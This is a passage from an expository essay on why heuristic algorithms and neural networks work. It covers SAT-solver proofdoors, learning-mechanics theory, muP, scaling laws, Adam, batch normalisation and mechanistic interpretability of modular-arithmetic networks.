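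Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the 1990s. Suppose a problem has four clauses, "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c". The solver first tries setting a to false. The first clause then requires b to be true, and the second requires it to be false. From this conflict the solver learns a new clause, "a", which it keeps permanently. But if a is true, the other two clauses require c to be both true and false, so no solution exists. Real solvers do the same with millions of learned clauses, and use rules of thumb to choose which variable to set next.

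The solver's answers can be formally verified. If it finds a solution, anyone can check it, and if it finds that there is none, the learned clauses form a proof that a small independent program can check. But nobody can derive in advance whether the solver will finish in a second or in a thousand years.

Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, review the attempts to explain the speed of CDCL solvers. The ratio of clauses to variables, an early candidate, predicts difficulty well for random formulas but not for industrial ones. Formulas whose variables are connected in a narrow, chain-like way can be solved by provably fast algorithms, but real formulas that are not narrow are often easy too. Another idea was that a few key variables, called a backdoor, control the rest, but in practice backdoors are often large and their size hardly correlates with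 running time. Industrial formulas tend to split into loosely connected communities of variables, but so do some formulas that are provably hard. Singh and colleagues conclude that after decades of effort there is still no rigorous account of which real formulas are easy and why.

Theorists have explained failures better than successes. For instance, they have proved that CDCL needs a number of steps exponential in n to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes. They are also still working out how basic algorithms compare. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) concerns the gap between CDCL and DPLL, a 1960s method that does not learn clauses.

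Singh and colleagues propose a new explanation, which they call a proofdoor. They divide a contradictory formula into k chunks and summarise what each chunk, together with the previous summary, implies for the rest. If every summary is short, a solver can work through the formula one chunk at a time and forget the details behind it. They prove that the formula then has a proof of at most about

n × 3^(w + s) × k × c

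steps, where n is the number of variables, c the number of clauses in a summary, w a measure of how tangled each chunk is, and s the number of clauses from the previous summary that any clause in the next one depends on. If w and s are no larger than log₂ n, and k and c no larger than n, this is about n^6.2. That is a high power, but it is still polynomial. They showed that a standard question about circuits that add decimal numbers has small proofdoors. However, their theorem about solvers assumes an idealised one that always makes the right guesses, and it is NP-hard to find out whether a given formula has a proofdoor of a given size.

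Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the idea two months later in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*. They used a solver to check whether each of 766 hardware designs could go wrong at each clock cycle up to 100. The solving time grew linearly with the size of the formula for 333 designs, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148. The other 17 had too few data points. So SAT solvers are fast on only some industrial problems, even within a single type. The older explanations did not separate the fast designs from the slow ones, since the formulas for both had similar clause ratios, small widths and strong communities.

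Proofdoors did better. In fast families the summaries usually stayed small, and the solver's learned clauses covered them in order, as the theory predicts. In slow families the summaries that the researchers could compute grew exponentially. In one design, solving time grew exponentially for odd numbers of cycles and linearly for even ones, and proofdoor size followed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the clause order in the fast families, along with some superficial details that do not affect the difficulty in principle. Solving time rose by 738% on average, and many proofdoors grew.

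The evidence has a large gap because the computations often ran out of time on the slow families. With one method of constructing summaries, the check finished for 133 fast families and 18 slow ones, and the solver covered the summaries in perfect order in 102 of the fast families and 7 of the slow ones. With another method, it did so in 41 of 48 fast families and 3 of 4 slow ones, but four slow families are too few to show a difference. The researchers also tried only a few of the many possible summaries for each formula and left out the 268 polynomial families. This is a promising hypothesis about one kind of formula. If it holds up, it will provide an explanation for SAT solvers some thirty years after they became useful, but not a quick way to predict how long a new formula will take.

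### What the successes have in common

A short description and a precise goal clearly help an algorithm gain a theory. The rules of A* and the simplex method fit on a page, and their goals are precise: A* finds the lowest-cost path, and the simplex method finds the largest value of c·x. MYCIN as a whole had neither feature. Its arithmetic was short enough to analyse and gained a theory, but its hundreds of medical rules never did.

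But genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and basic SAT solvers also have short descriptions and precise goals. They are harder to explain mainly because researchers lack a usable description of the problems people give them. The proof about A* requires that the estimate is never too high, which a user can often check. The latest work on the simplex method depends on the scale and width of the problem, which Bach and colleagues measured. For annealing, the corresponding quantity is the depth of the deepest trap, which is usually unknown. For SAT, researchers have spent decades looking for the right quantity.

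The successes also involved changes to the algorithm. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael changed the Graph Traverser's formula before they proved anything, and belief networks replaced certainty factors. Bach and Huiberts added a random choice to the simplex method to make the proof work. Such changes are harmless if the version covered by the proof stays close to the one in use, but in the case of annealing the two are far apart.

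Trained networks meet these conditions only in part. The training procedure resembles the algorithms in this section because it has a short description and an exact goal. Popular refinements such as Adam and batch normalisation add only a few lines. Training could plausibly acquire a theory as the simplex method did, after a long delay and for a slightly simplified version of the procedure. The finished network is less like these algorithms. It can have billions of parameters, and no specialist wrote them as specialists wrote MYCIN's rules. What people want from it is often as hard to specify as good advice about meningitis. Its inputs can be any image or text, and nobody has found a description of them even as good as "a linear program of moderate width".

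More modestly, a heuristic system can produce formally certain results without becoming a formal system itself, as long as someone can state precisely what counts as a correct answer. People trust the answers of SAT solvers without understanding the search, because each answer comes with a proof that a simple program can check. Answers to linear programs can be checked too. In the example above, anyone can see that x₃ = 1 is the best possible value, because the last limit is x₃ ≤ 1 − x₂/4 and x₂ is never negative.

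## The mathematical theory of how networks learn

Mathematicians have been looking for a theory of training for decades. For most of that time they wanted guarantees, but that approach faced serious problems in 2016.

### From guarantees to predictions

Statistical learning theory, the dominant approach from the mid-1980s, tried to limit the error that a trained system can make on new examples. A typical result has the form

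test error ≤ training error + complexity term.

The complexity term grows with the variety of functions the system could have learned and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post about the history of this approach, explains why neural networks were a problem for it. By the standard measures of complexity, even a network with 100,000 weights should be useless on new data. Yet by the mid-2010s, the best image classifiers were networks with tens of millions of weights. Theorists hoped to find a new measure by which practical networks would count as simple.

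In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "lorry". The networks memorised the random labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, in only 1.5 to 3.5 times as many steps as they needed with the correct labels. Nobody can predict random labels, so the error on new images was about 90%, the same as for guessing. Since the training error was close to zero, the complexity term for these networks must be at least about 90 percentage points. If the term depends only on the type of network and the training method, it is just as large when the labels are correct. The theorem then cannot guarantee that networks trained on correct labels do better than guessing.

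A network that can memorise anything may still predict well, because training leads to particular weights among the many that fit the data. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which requires w₁ + w₂ = 2. Infinitely many pairs fit, including 100 and −98. Gradient descent, the usual training method, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Here it changes both weights by the same amount, so if they start at zero, they end at 1 and 1, which has the smallest sum of squares of any pair that fits. Zhang and colleagues discussed linear models of this kind. They also found a case where the model with larger weights predicted better, so a preference for small weights is only part of the explanation.

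Many theorists have since given up on guarantees and tried to predict what usually happens. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, Jamie Simon and 13 co-authors argue that a theory of this kind is emerging and propose calling it learning mechanics. It treats the weights as moving through the space of possible settings during training, roughly as an object moves under forces. The theory describes coarse statistics of this motion, such as the average error, without following each weight. It favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". If it succeeds, it will explain and forecast training, but it will not prove that a finished network always has some property.

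Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence:

1. simplified networks whose training people can solve exactly,
2. limits in which very large networks become easier to describe,
3. simple empirical laws,
4. a growing understanding of the settings that engineers choose before training,
5. behaviour that recurs in very different networks.

They also write that the main obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". By opacity they mean hidden parts, and training has none, since researchers can record every weight at every step. But the weights influence one another in complicated ways, and nobody has a simple description of the data. A researcher in the field makes the same point in *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to the paper. Physicists usually discover special cases first and the general law later, whereas people who study deep learning already know the law.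 Knowing the law makes a theory unusually easy to test, but it does not show that a short theory exists, since the rules of Wolfram's irreducible programs are also completely known.

### A network with two weights

The simplest solvable model of a deep network has two layers with one unit each, and no nonlinear function. It multiplies its input x by a weight a and the result by a weight b, so its output is abx. Suppose that the correct output is sx, and write u for the product ab. If the inputs have an average square of 1, we can take the error to be ½(s − u)². Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the weights at the rates

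da/dt = b(s − u),
db/dt = a(s − u).

If the weights start equal, they stay equal, so a² = b² = u. The product therefore changes at the rate

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

The same equation describes a population that grows until it reaches a limit. Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. If u starts at u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)],

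and u reaches half of s at the time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s).

Starting from u₀ = 0.01, the two-layer network gets half-way to its target in about 0.75 time units if s = 4 and about 2.3 if s = 1. At 0.75 time units, the network with s = 1 has reached only about 4% of its target. A model with a single weight w, which follows dw/dt = s − w, gets half-way in about 0.69 time units whatever s is. The two-layer network learns stronger targets faster because each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other.

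In 2014 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that larger linear networks can behave like many copies of this equation. Each copy describes one pattern in the data, in which a combination of inputs tends to go with a combination of outputs, and s is the strength of that pattern. For example, a network learning the properties of living things learns the difference between plants and animals before the difference between two kinds of bird, because the first difference affects more properties and is therefore a stronger pattern.

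This order may help networks cope with noise, because accidental patterns in a large data set are usually weak. An accidental pattern with s = 0.2 reaches its half-way point only after about 7.4 time units. If engineers stop training after 5 time units, the network has learned more than 99% of a real pattern with s = 1 but only 28% of the accidental one. Smaller starting weights put the half-way points further apart. With u₀ = 0.0001, they move to about 1.3 for s = 4 and 4.6 for s = 1.

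The solution requires uncorrelated inputs and specially chosen starting weights. A linear network with many layers can't compute anything that a single layer can't, so it is a model of how training proceeds, not of what deep networks can do. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, as one would expect from the linear model. Researchers can solve a few models that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs, but each covers a special case, and nobody has found a general one.

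### Settings that carry over to larger networks

Before training starts, engineers must choose numbers called hyperparameters. One of the most important is the learning rate η, which determines how far the weights move at each step. If it is too small, training takes too long, and if it is too large, the error can grow without limit. Engineers cannot afford to try twenty learning rates on a network that costs millions of dollars to train. They would like to find the best one on a small network and reuse it on the large one, but this does not work with the standard setup.

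In *learning mechanics*, an interview published by Imbue, the AI company that supports his research, Simon compares the problem to building a scale model of a bridge. A material's strength and the weight it carries change at different rates as a structure grows, so the model is useful only if engineers know which ratios to keep the same.

For a neural network, the important size is the width n, the number of units in a layer. A unit adds up n numbers, each multiplied by a weight. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the sum of n terms of equal size grows only like √n. Engineers therefore make the starting weights about 1/√n in size, which keeps the sum near 1. The changes during training do not cancel in this way, because gradient descent pushes every weight in the direction that helps. If each of the n weights moves by η, the sum changes by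 about nη. With 1,000 units and η = 0.001, that is a change of about 1. With 10,000 units and the same η, it is about 10, and training is likely to become unstable. The learning rate for these weights should therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n. (This form of the argument applies to optimisers such as Adam, which move each weight by about η however steep the error is.)

The weights that lead to the output need a different correction. Suppose the last hidden layer has n units, the output weights have the usual size of 1/√n, and training changes each unit's activity by δ. The output then changes by about n × (1/√n) × δ = √n × δ. With 10,000 units, each unit has to change by only 0.01 to change the output by 1, and in an infinitely wide network the necessary change is zero. Such a network can fit its data while its units respond to almost the same features as before training. Researchers call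 this lazy learning. It became popular with theorists because they can solve it exactly, but real networks learn new features. If the output weights have size 1/n instead, each unit has to change by about 1 to change the output by 1, whatever the width, and the learning is called rich.

The effect also appears in small networks. In an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues that Simon's group repeated, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly changed although its error fell, but when they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three units.

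In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu combined such corrections into a set of rules called maximal-update parametrisation, or μP. The rules let every layer change as much as it can without any quantity growing out of control as the width increases. They write each learning rate as

η = η₀ × n^c,

where the theory provides the exponent c, and engineers find η₀ by experiment on a small network. For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, c is −1. If a learning rate of 0.004 works best in the hidden layers at a width of 256, the rule recommends 0.000125 at a width of 8,192.

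Yang and colleagues tested the rules in 2022 on transformers, the type of network used for language models. They trained networks of several widths on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate fell as the networks became wider under the standard setup, while the best base rate η₀ stayed nearly constant under μP. They also tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large network.

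The theory describes infinitely wide networks, so it does not tell engineers how wide a small network must be for its best settings to carry over to a larger one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why μP works so well at ordinary widths. Later research suggests that the few most important quantities stabilize quickly as width increases.

Accounts conflict on how much AI companies rely on μP. Simon says in the interview that it "was used a lot around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and has since become part of how people think about enlarging models. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to the paper, treats such methods as the notable exception in a field with little practical benefit, but reports that engineers the reviewer spoke to have not found academic theories of this kind useful for large language models. Both statements are hearsay, and companies publish little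 about how they choose their settings. The reviewer also points out that people can find the same rules by experiment or with toy models. The arithmetic above is such a toy model, so the elaborate mathematics of the original papers may have been unnecessary, though μP would still be a theory, just a simple one.

Theory has also produced a rule about batch size, the number of examples the training program averages over at each step. With plain gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the course of training almost unchanged. For optimisers such as Adam, theorists recommend multiplying the learning rate by √2 instead of 2 when the batch size doubles.

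### Scaling laws

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. As Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, explains, it typically has the form

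L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The other constants come from fitting the curve to the results of many smaller training runs.

A well-known fit comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models for a 2022 paper. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, recovered much of the data from one of the paper's charts and found that the published constants did not fit it well. Their own estimate was roughly

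L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.07, or about 1.98 (the terms shown are rounded). Ten times as many parameters and tokens would require about a hundred times as much computation and reduce the loss to about 1.89. The model would then typically give the correct token a probability of about 15% instead of 14%. Small differences in loss can still go with large differences in what a model can do.

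The original constants give 1.94 for the smaller model, close to 1.98, but 1.81 for the larger one, where the gap is twice as large. They also put L∞ at 1.69 rather than 1.82. Two curves that are fairly close where there are data can therefore predict different values for both the next model and the eventual limit.

Within its range, a scaling law lets a company forecast the average loss of an expensive model before paying to train it. It does not predict which tasks the model will be able to do, or how a different design trained on different data would perform. Rare failures are also hard to detect from the average. If a model gives the correct token a probability of almost zero in one case in a million, so that its loss there is 20 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.000018.

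Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponents. One candidate explanation is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Another is that tasks consist of many small skills whose frequencies follow a power law. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks. *thoughts on learning mechanics* calls predicting them a particularly good test of a theory, because a single exponent reflects the data, the design of the network and the training method. Nguyen contrasts such regularities with the law of gravity, which holds for the Moon as well as for objects on Earth. Most predictions about deep learning apply only to systems much like those already measured.

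Theorists have managed to explain at least part of another regularity, which concerns how sharply the error curves. Suppose that along one direction the error is ½hw², where h is the curvature. A step of gradient descent replaces w by

w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w.

This brings w closer to zero only if h is less than 2/η. If η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At h = 210, each step multiplies w by −1.1, so w changes sign and grows in size by 10% each time. Even so, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that typical networks keep learning when the largest curvature reaches this limit. The curvature rises to about 2/η and stays there, while the error continues to fall over the long run. The following year, Alex Damian and colleagues explained how training stays stable. The growing swings push the weights towards regions where the error curves less sharply, which stops the swings from growing further. The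 resulting predictions closely match experiments, but those experiments used all the training data at every step, which engineers almost never do with large networks. Nobody has a good quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises to the limit.

Other regularities hold across different designs. For example, three image generators, one built quite differently from the others, produced nearly identical pictures when started from the same random noise. Large networks also seem to represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from text and others from images. If this is right, researchers may not need a new theory for every network. However, work published in 2026 found that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how people measure similarity.

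### Adam and batch normalisation

Two of the most popular tools in deep learning came with explanations that turned out to be wrong. One of these was a proof. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced the optimiser Adam in 2014. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient g (the slope of the error) and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

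Adam then changes the weight by −ηm/√v, apart from small corrections. Kingma and Ba offered a proof that, on convex problems, Adam's average error approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights.

In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found a mistake in the proof. It assumed that the effective step size, η/√v, never increases, but it can increase whenever v falls. They also constructed simple problems on which Adam fails. In one, a single number x must stay between −1 and 1, and the error is 3x on every third step and −x on the other two. Over three steps the errors add up to x, so the best choice is x = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, once v has settled into a repeating cycle, the large gradient moves x to the left by 1.05η, and the two small ones move it to the right by 0.76η and 0.97η. Adam therefore drifts to x = 1, the worst answer, because dividing by √v weakens the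 rare large gradient more than the frequent small ones.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant that always uses the largest v so far, so the effective step size never increases. Other researchers later found and repaired a gap in the variant's proof, but most engineers kept using ordinary Adam. In 2022 Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved that Adam needs no modification if β₂ is close enough to 1 for the problem at hand. In the example, the usual value of 0.999 keeps √v near 1.91, and three steps move x left by about 0.52η in total. Reddi's group had shown that for any fixed settings there is some problem on which Adam fails, but engineers start with a problem and then choose the settings.

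The faulty proof did little harm, because it was never the reason people used Adam. It assumed a convex problem, which training a neural network is not, so even a correct version would not have applied. Zhang's theorem covers nonconvex problems, but it shows only that Adam eventually gets close to a point where the slope of the error is zero. The theorem does not explain why Adam trains large language models better than plain gradient descent, which Simon and colleagues list as an open question.

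The original explanation for why batch normalisation works failed in an experiment. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the method in 2015. It takes a unit's outputs for a batch of examples, subtracts the mean of those outputs and divides by their standard deviation. For example, it turns 2, 4, 6 and 8 into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then rescales and shifts the results by two learned amounts. Networks trained much faster with batch normalisation, and Ioffe and Szegedy attributed this to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", which is the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as training changes the layers before it. Later layers have to adapt to this change, and normalisation was supposed to keep the distribution stable.

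In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested whether batch normalisation improves training by making the inputs to later layers more stable. They added random noise after each normalisation step and changed the mean and spread of the noise at every training step, which made those inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation. If stability were the reason for the improvement, the noisy network should have trained slowly, but it trained almost as fast as one with ordinary batch normalisation and clearly faster than one with none.

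Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that the method makes the error surface smoother, so that the slope at one point remains a good guide over a longer step. They gave mathematical arguments for this in simplified settings. The question is still open in general, and Simon and colleagues hope future solvable models will help explain normalisation layers.

### What the sceptics say

People have tried for decades to develop a theory of deep learning and still don't have one, which is the simplest reason to doubt that they will. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting networks are only a few years old, experiments are quick and inexpensive, and many more researchers now work on the subject. They add that most major sciences took at least several decades to develop. These are good explanations for why there is no theory yet, but they are not evidence that one is coming. Even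 researchers working towards a theory describe the progress so far modestly. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025), an introduction written by supporters of learning mechanics, calls the field's successes "notable but few", and Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still find that practice has far outpaced theory.

In a discussion under *The paper that killed deep learning theory* about how much to expect from an immature theory, a commenter compared the field to physics before the Second World War. Physicists then understood hydrogen atoms and some limiting cases, and a critic could have complained that none of this explained the Sun. The post's author replied that physicists already knew by the 1930s what the Sun is made of and had a good idea of where its energy comes from. Scaling laws resemble the statistical relationships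 astronomers had found between the brightness and temperature of stars, but deep learning has no counterpart to the discovery of the Sun's composition or energy source. The author supports more research on theory, but thinks learning mechanics has lowered its ambitions so far that it is no longer interesting.

Theorems about limits can also be true but irrelevant. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes this objection to singular learning theory, a related programme based on the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work. The theory's predictions become exact as the number of training examples grows forever while the network stays the same size. But real networks have so many parameters that the number of examples needed is exponentially large in the worst case. Some of the predictions also require certain quantities to be exactly zero. In one example based on weights from real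 networks, these quantities instead shrink gradually, so that the thousandth is perhaps 6% as large as the first. The post values the experiments that the programme has inspired but calls its central theorem "true but boring" for realistic models. Simulated annealing has a similar problem, because its convergence proof requires cooling too slow for anyone to use.

Simon and colleagues accept that they are a long way from explaining large language models. For now they hope for "local theories" of parts of the process, such as the rules for learning rates. This is a reasonable fallback, but a collection of local theories would be less than they promise in their paper's title. *Quick Paper Review* concludes that they make a better case for some theory than for a broad or useful one, and criticizes most of the research so far for explaining results that people already knew.

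Some critics think researchers should study the data instead. Networks with different designs perform similarly, which suggests that much of the explanation lies in what they learn from. One commenter on the review argued that the failure of sophisticated theories to explain the best language models supports this view. But as the reviewer answered, the experiment with random labels had already shown in 2016 that a theory must account for the data. The learner matters too, since some systems cannot learn from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want both kinds of theory. A theory of data is probably harder to develop. For example, writing Python code is clearly more like writing Ruby code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the mathematics of the three tasks.

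Another objection is that AI systems will soon work out the theory themselves. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that people will probably work alongside AI systems for some time, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand. The prediction that people will keep working alongside AI is the least certain of these. Williamson recalls that when he began preparing a lecture in May 2026, he still thought he had to convince mathematicians that language models could sometimes help with research. Within months, they no longer needed convincing. The argument about oversight applies whoever finds the theory, but only if the theory answers the questions overseers ask.

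Many of those questions are about particular networks. According to *Quick Paper Review*, learning mechanics offers no hope of discovering which algorithm a given network has learned, let alone of auditing it. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare their subject to physics and leave the meaning of what a network has learned to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. With a perfect theory of training, the hospital's engineers might be able to predict that a larger network would label 97% of scans correctly instead of 95%, and work out which learning rate to use. They would still not know whether the network measures the outline of a tumour or detects the mark left by the old scanner.

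## Experiments that take trained networks apart

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal computations that produce it. Researchers start from the trained weights and try to work out which algorithm the network runs, much as a programmer reconstructs lost source code from a working program. If they succeed, they can understand a previously opaque network as an algorithm, even though nobody designed it. They have come closest with very small networks that do arithmetic.

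### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the other questions correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

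Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents the numbers as points on a circle, like a clock face with 113 hours, and computes its answer in three steps.

1. It turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is the number of times the point goes round as a runs from 0 to 113.
2. It adds the angles of the two inputs by means of the identities
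cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The network does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the candidate with the highest total. With only one frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998, leaving little room for error. With all five counted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

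The researchers first suspected that the network used this method because almost everything inside it rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 units in its hidden layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency.

To test the explanation, they removed or replaced parts of the network, a procedure called ablation. The explanation implies that only ten combinations of hidden units matter, one sine and one cosine for each of five frequencies. The table shows how the loss changed. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

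| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten combinations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten combinations | 5.27 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the output | 0.00000007 |

The network performed slightly better after the researchers deleted the parts that should be irrelevant under their explanation, and worse than guessing after they deleted the parts that should be essential. This is much stronger evidence than the lesions in the microprocessor experiment, because these researchers had a theory of which parts should matter.

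The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand grokking. They measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training with only its five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network was already building the trigonometric method, though its answers to new questions remained poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when it discarded the memorised answers. However, the researchers could not predict when the improvement would occur.

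This explanation satisfies most of the checklist for claims of understanding, but it is incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed that the hidden layer produces the right sines and cosines, but not how. The paper sets out to explain this by treating the layer as performing numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up thin strips.

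### Similar networks with a different method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms, so researchers cannot assume that the algorithm they find in one network is the one another uses. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. A nearly identical one, in which they held the attention constant (the part that determines how much each position in the input contributes), used another method, which they call the Pizza.

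The Pizza method also places the two numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point half-way between them. The direction of this midpoint from the centre indicates the sum, much as a point on a pizza belongs to a particular slice. The method has trouble when the two numbers are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the network cannot tell the two sums apart. The outputs therefore contain an extra factor:

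Clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the altered network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. One circle gave the correct answer 33% of the time, but three together reached 91%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. Small changes to a network's width or attention could switch it between the two methods. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel, and others used methods without circles.

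So an explanation of one network may be wrong for another that gives the same answers. The hospital's engineers would have to repeat their investigation whenever they retrained the scan network, unless the old and new networks' methods had something in common at a more abstract level.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that they do, comparing both methods to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from several remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of candidates spaced at regular steps round the circle, and only the correct answer fits all the groups well. The theory predicts that the number of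 frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments with many moduli confirmed this. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds that networks trained on this task tend to arrange their outputs in a common shape, though its evidence covers only modular addition. In Marr's terms, the same theory of the task may describe all these networks even though they follow different steps.

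A network can also look more complicated than it is because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks also use addition on a circle. Multiplication becomes addition if one writes each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remained. This case illustrates Marr's warning that failing to find a simple theory does not show that none exists.

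In all these cases, researchers already knew the relevant mathematics, so they could recognise trigonometry or discrete logarithms in the network. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to recognise a tumour or write a persuasive letter.

### Explanations that shorten proofs

We can prove how accurate the modular-addition network is by running it on all 12,769 possible inputs, without understanding how it works. This soon becomes impossible as the number of possible inputs grows, but a good explanation of the network should make a shorter proof possible, as the argument about pivots did for quicksort.

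Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting weights. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Each had a single attention layer, and all worked in much the same way. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 480 times as much as 35. The network then copies whichever number gets the most attention.

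Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any network of this design, the number never exceeds that network's true accuracy. If the program returns 0.95, the network provably answers at least 95% of lists correctly. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies for such proofs and applied them to all 151 networks.

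| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also bound the parts of the network separately | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of adding the bounds | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because the network blends contributions from the numbers it attends to. If it answers correctly for every list made up of the largest number, the last number and one other number, it also answers correctly for lists that mix several others. Using this fact reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the proven accuracy by a further 25 points.

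The networks are the same in every row. The bound falls because a shorter proof must use the worst case for whatever it leaves unexamined. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 points to the correct answer for some lists and 0 for others, while another part does the reverse, so the total is always 10. A proof that treats the parts separately must use the minimum of 0 for each, so it can guarantee only a total of 0. A proof that took into account how the parts are related could guarantee the full 10. Accordingly, when Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length, the bounds were higher for networks that fit the explanation better, meaning that their attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers.

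Small errors that nobody can explain are the main difficulty. The attention in these networks comes from multiplying four matrices, and a simple approximation to the result is very accurate. But if a proof approximates each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst way, the error bound is orders of magnitude too large, and the proven accuracy can fall to nearly zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks the errors just happen to cancel, with no short explanation for why they don't build up. If so, there may be no short worst-case proof for those networks either, however well people understand the main mechanism.

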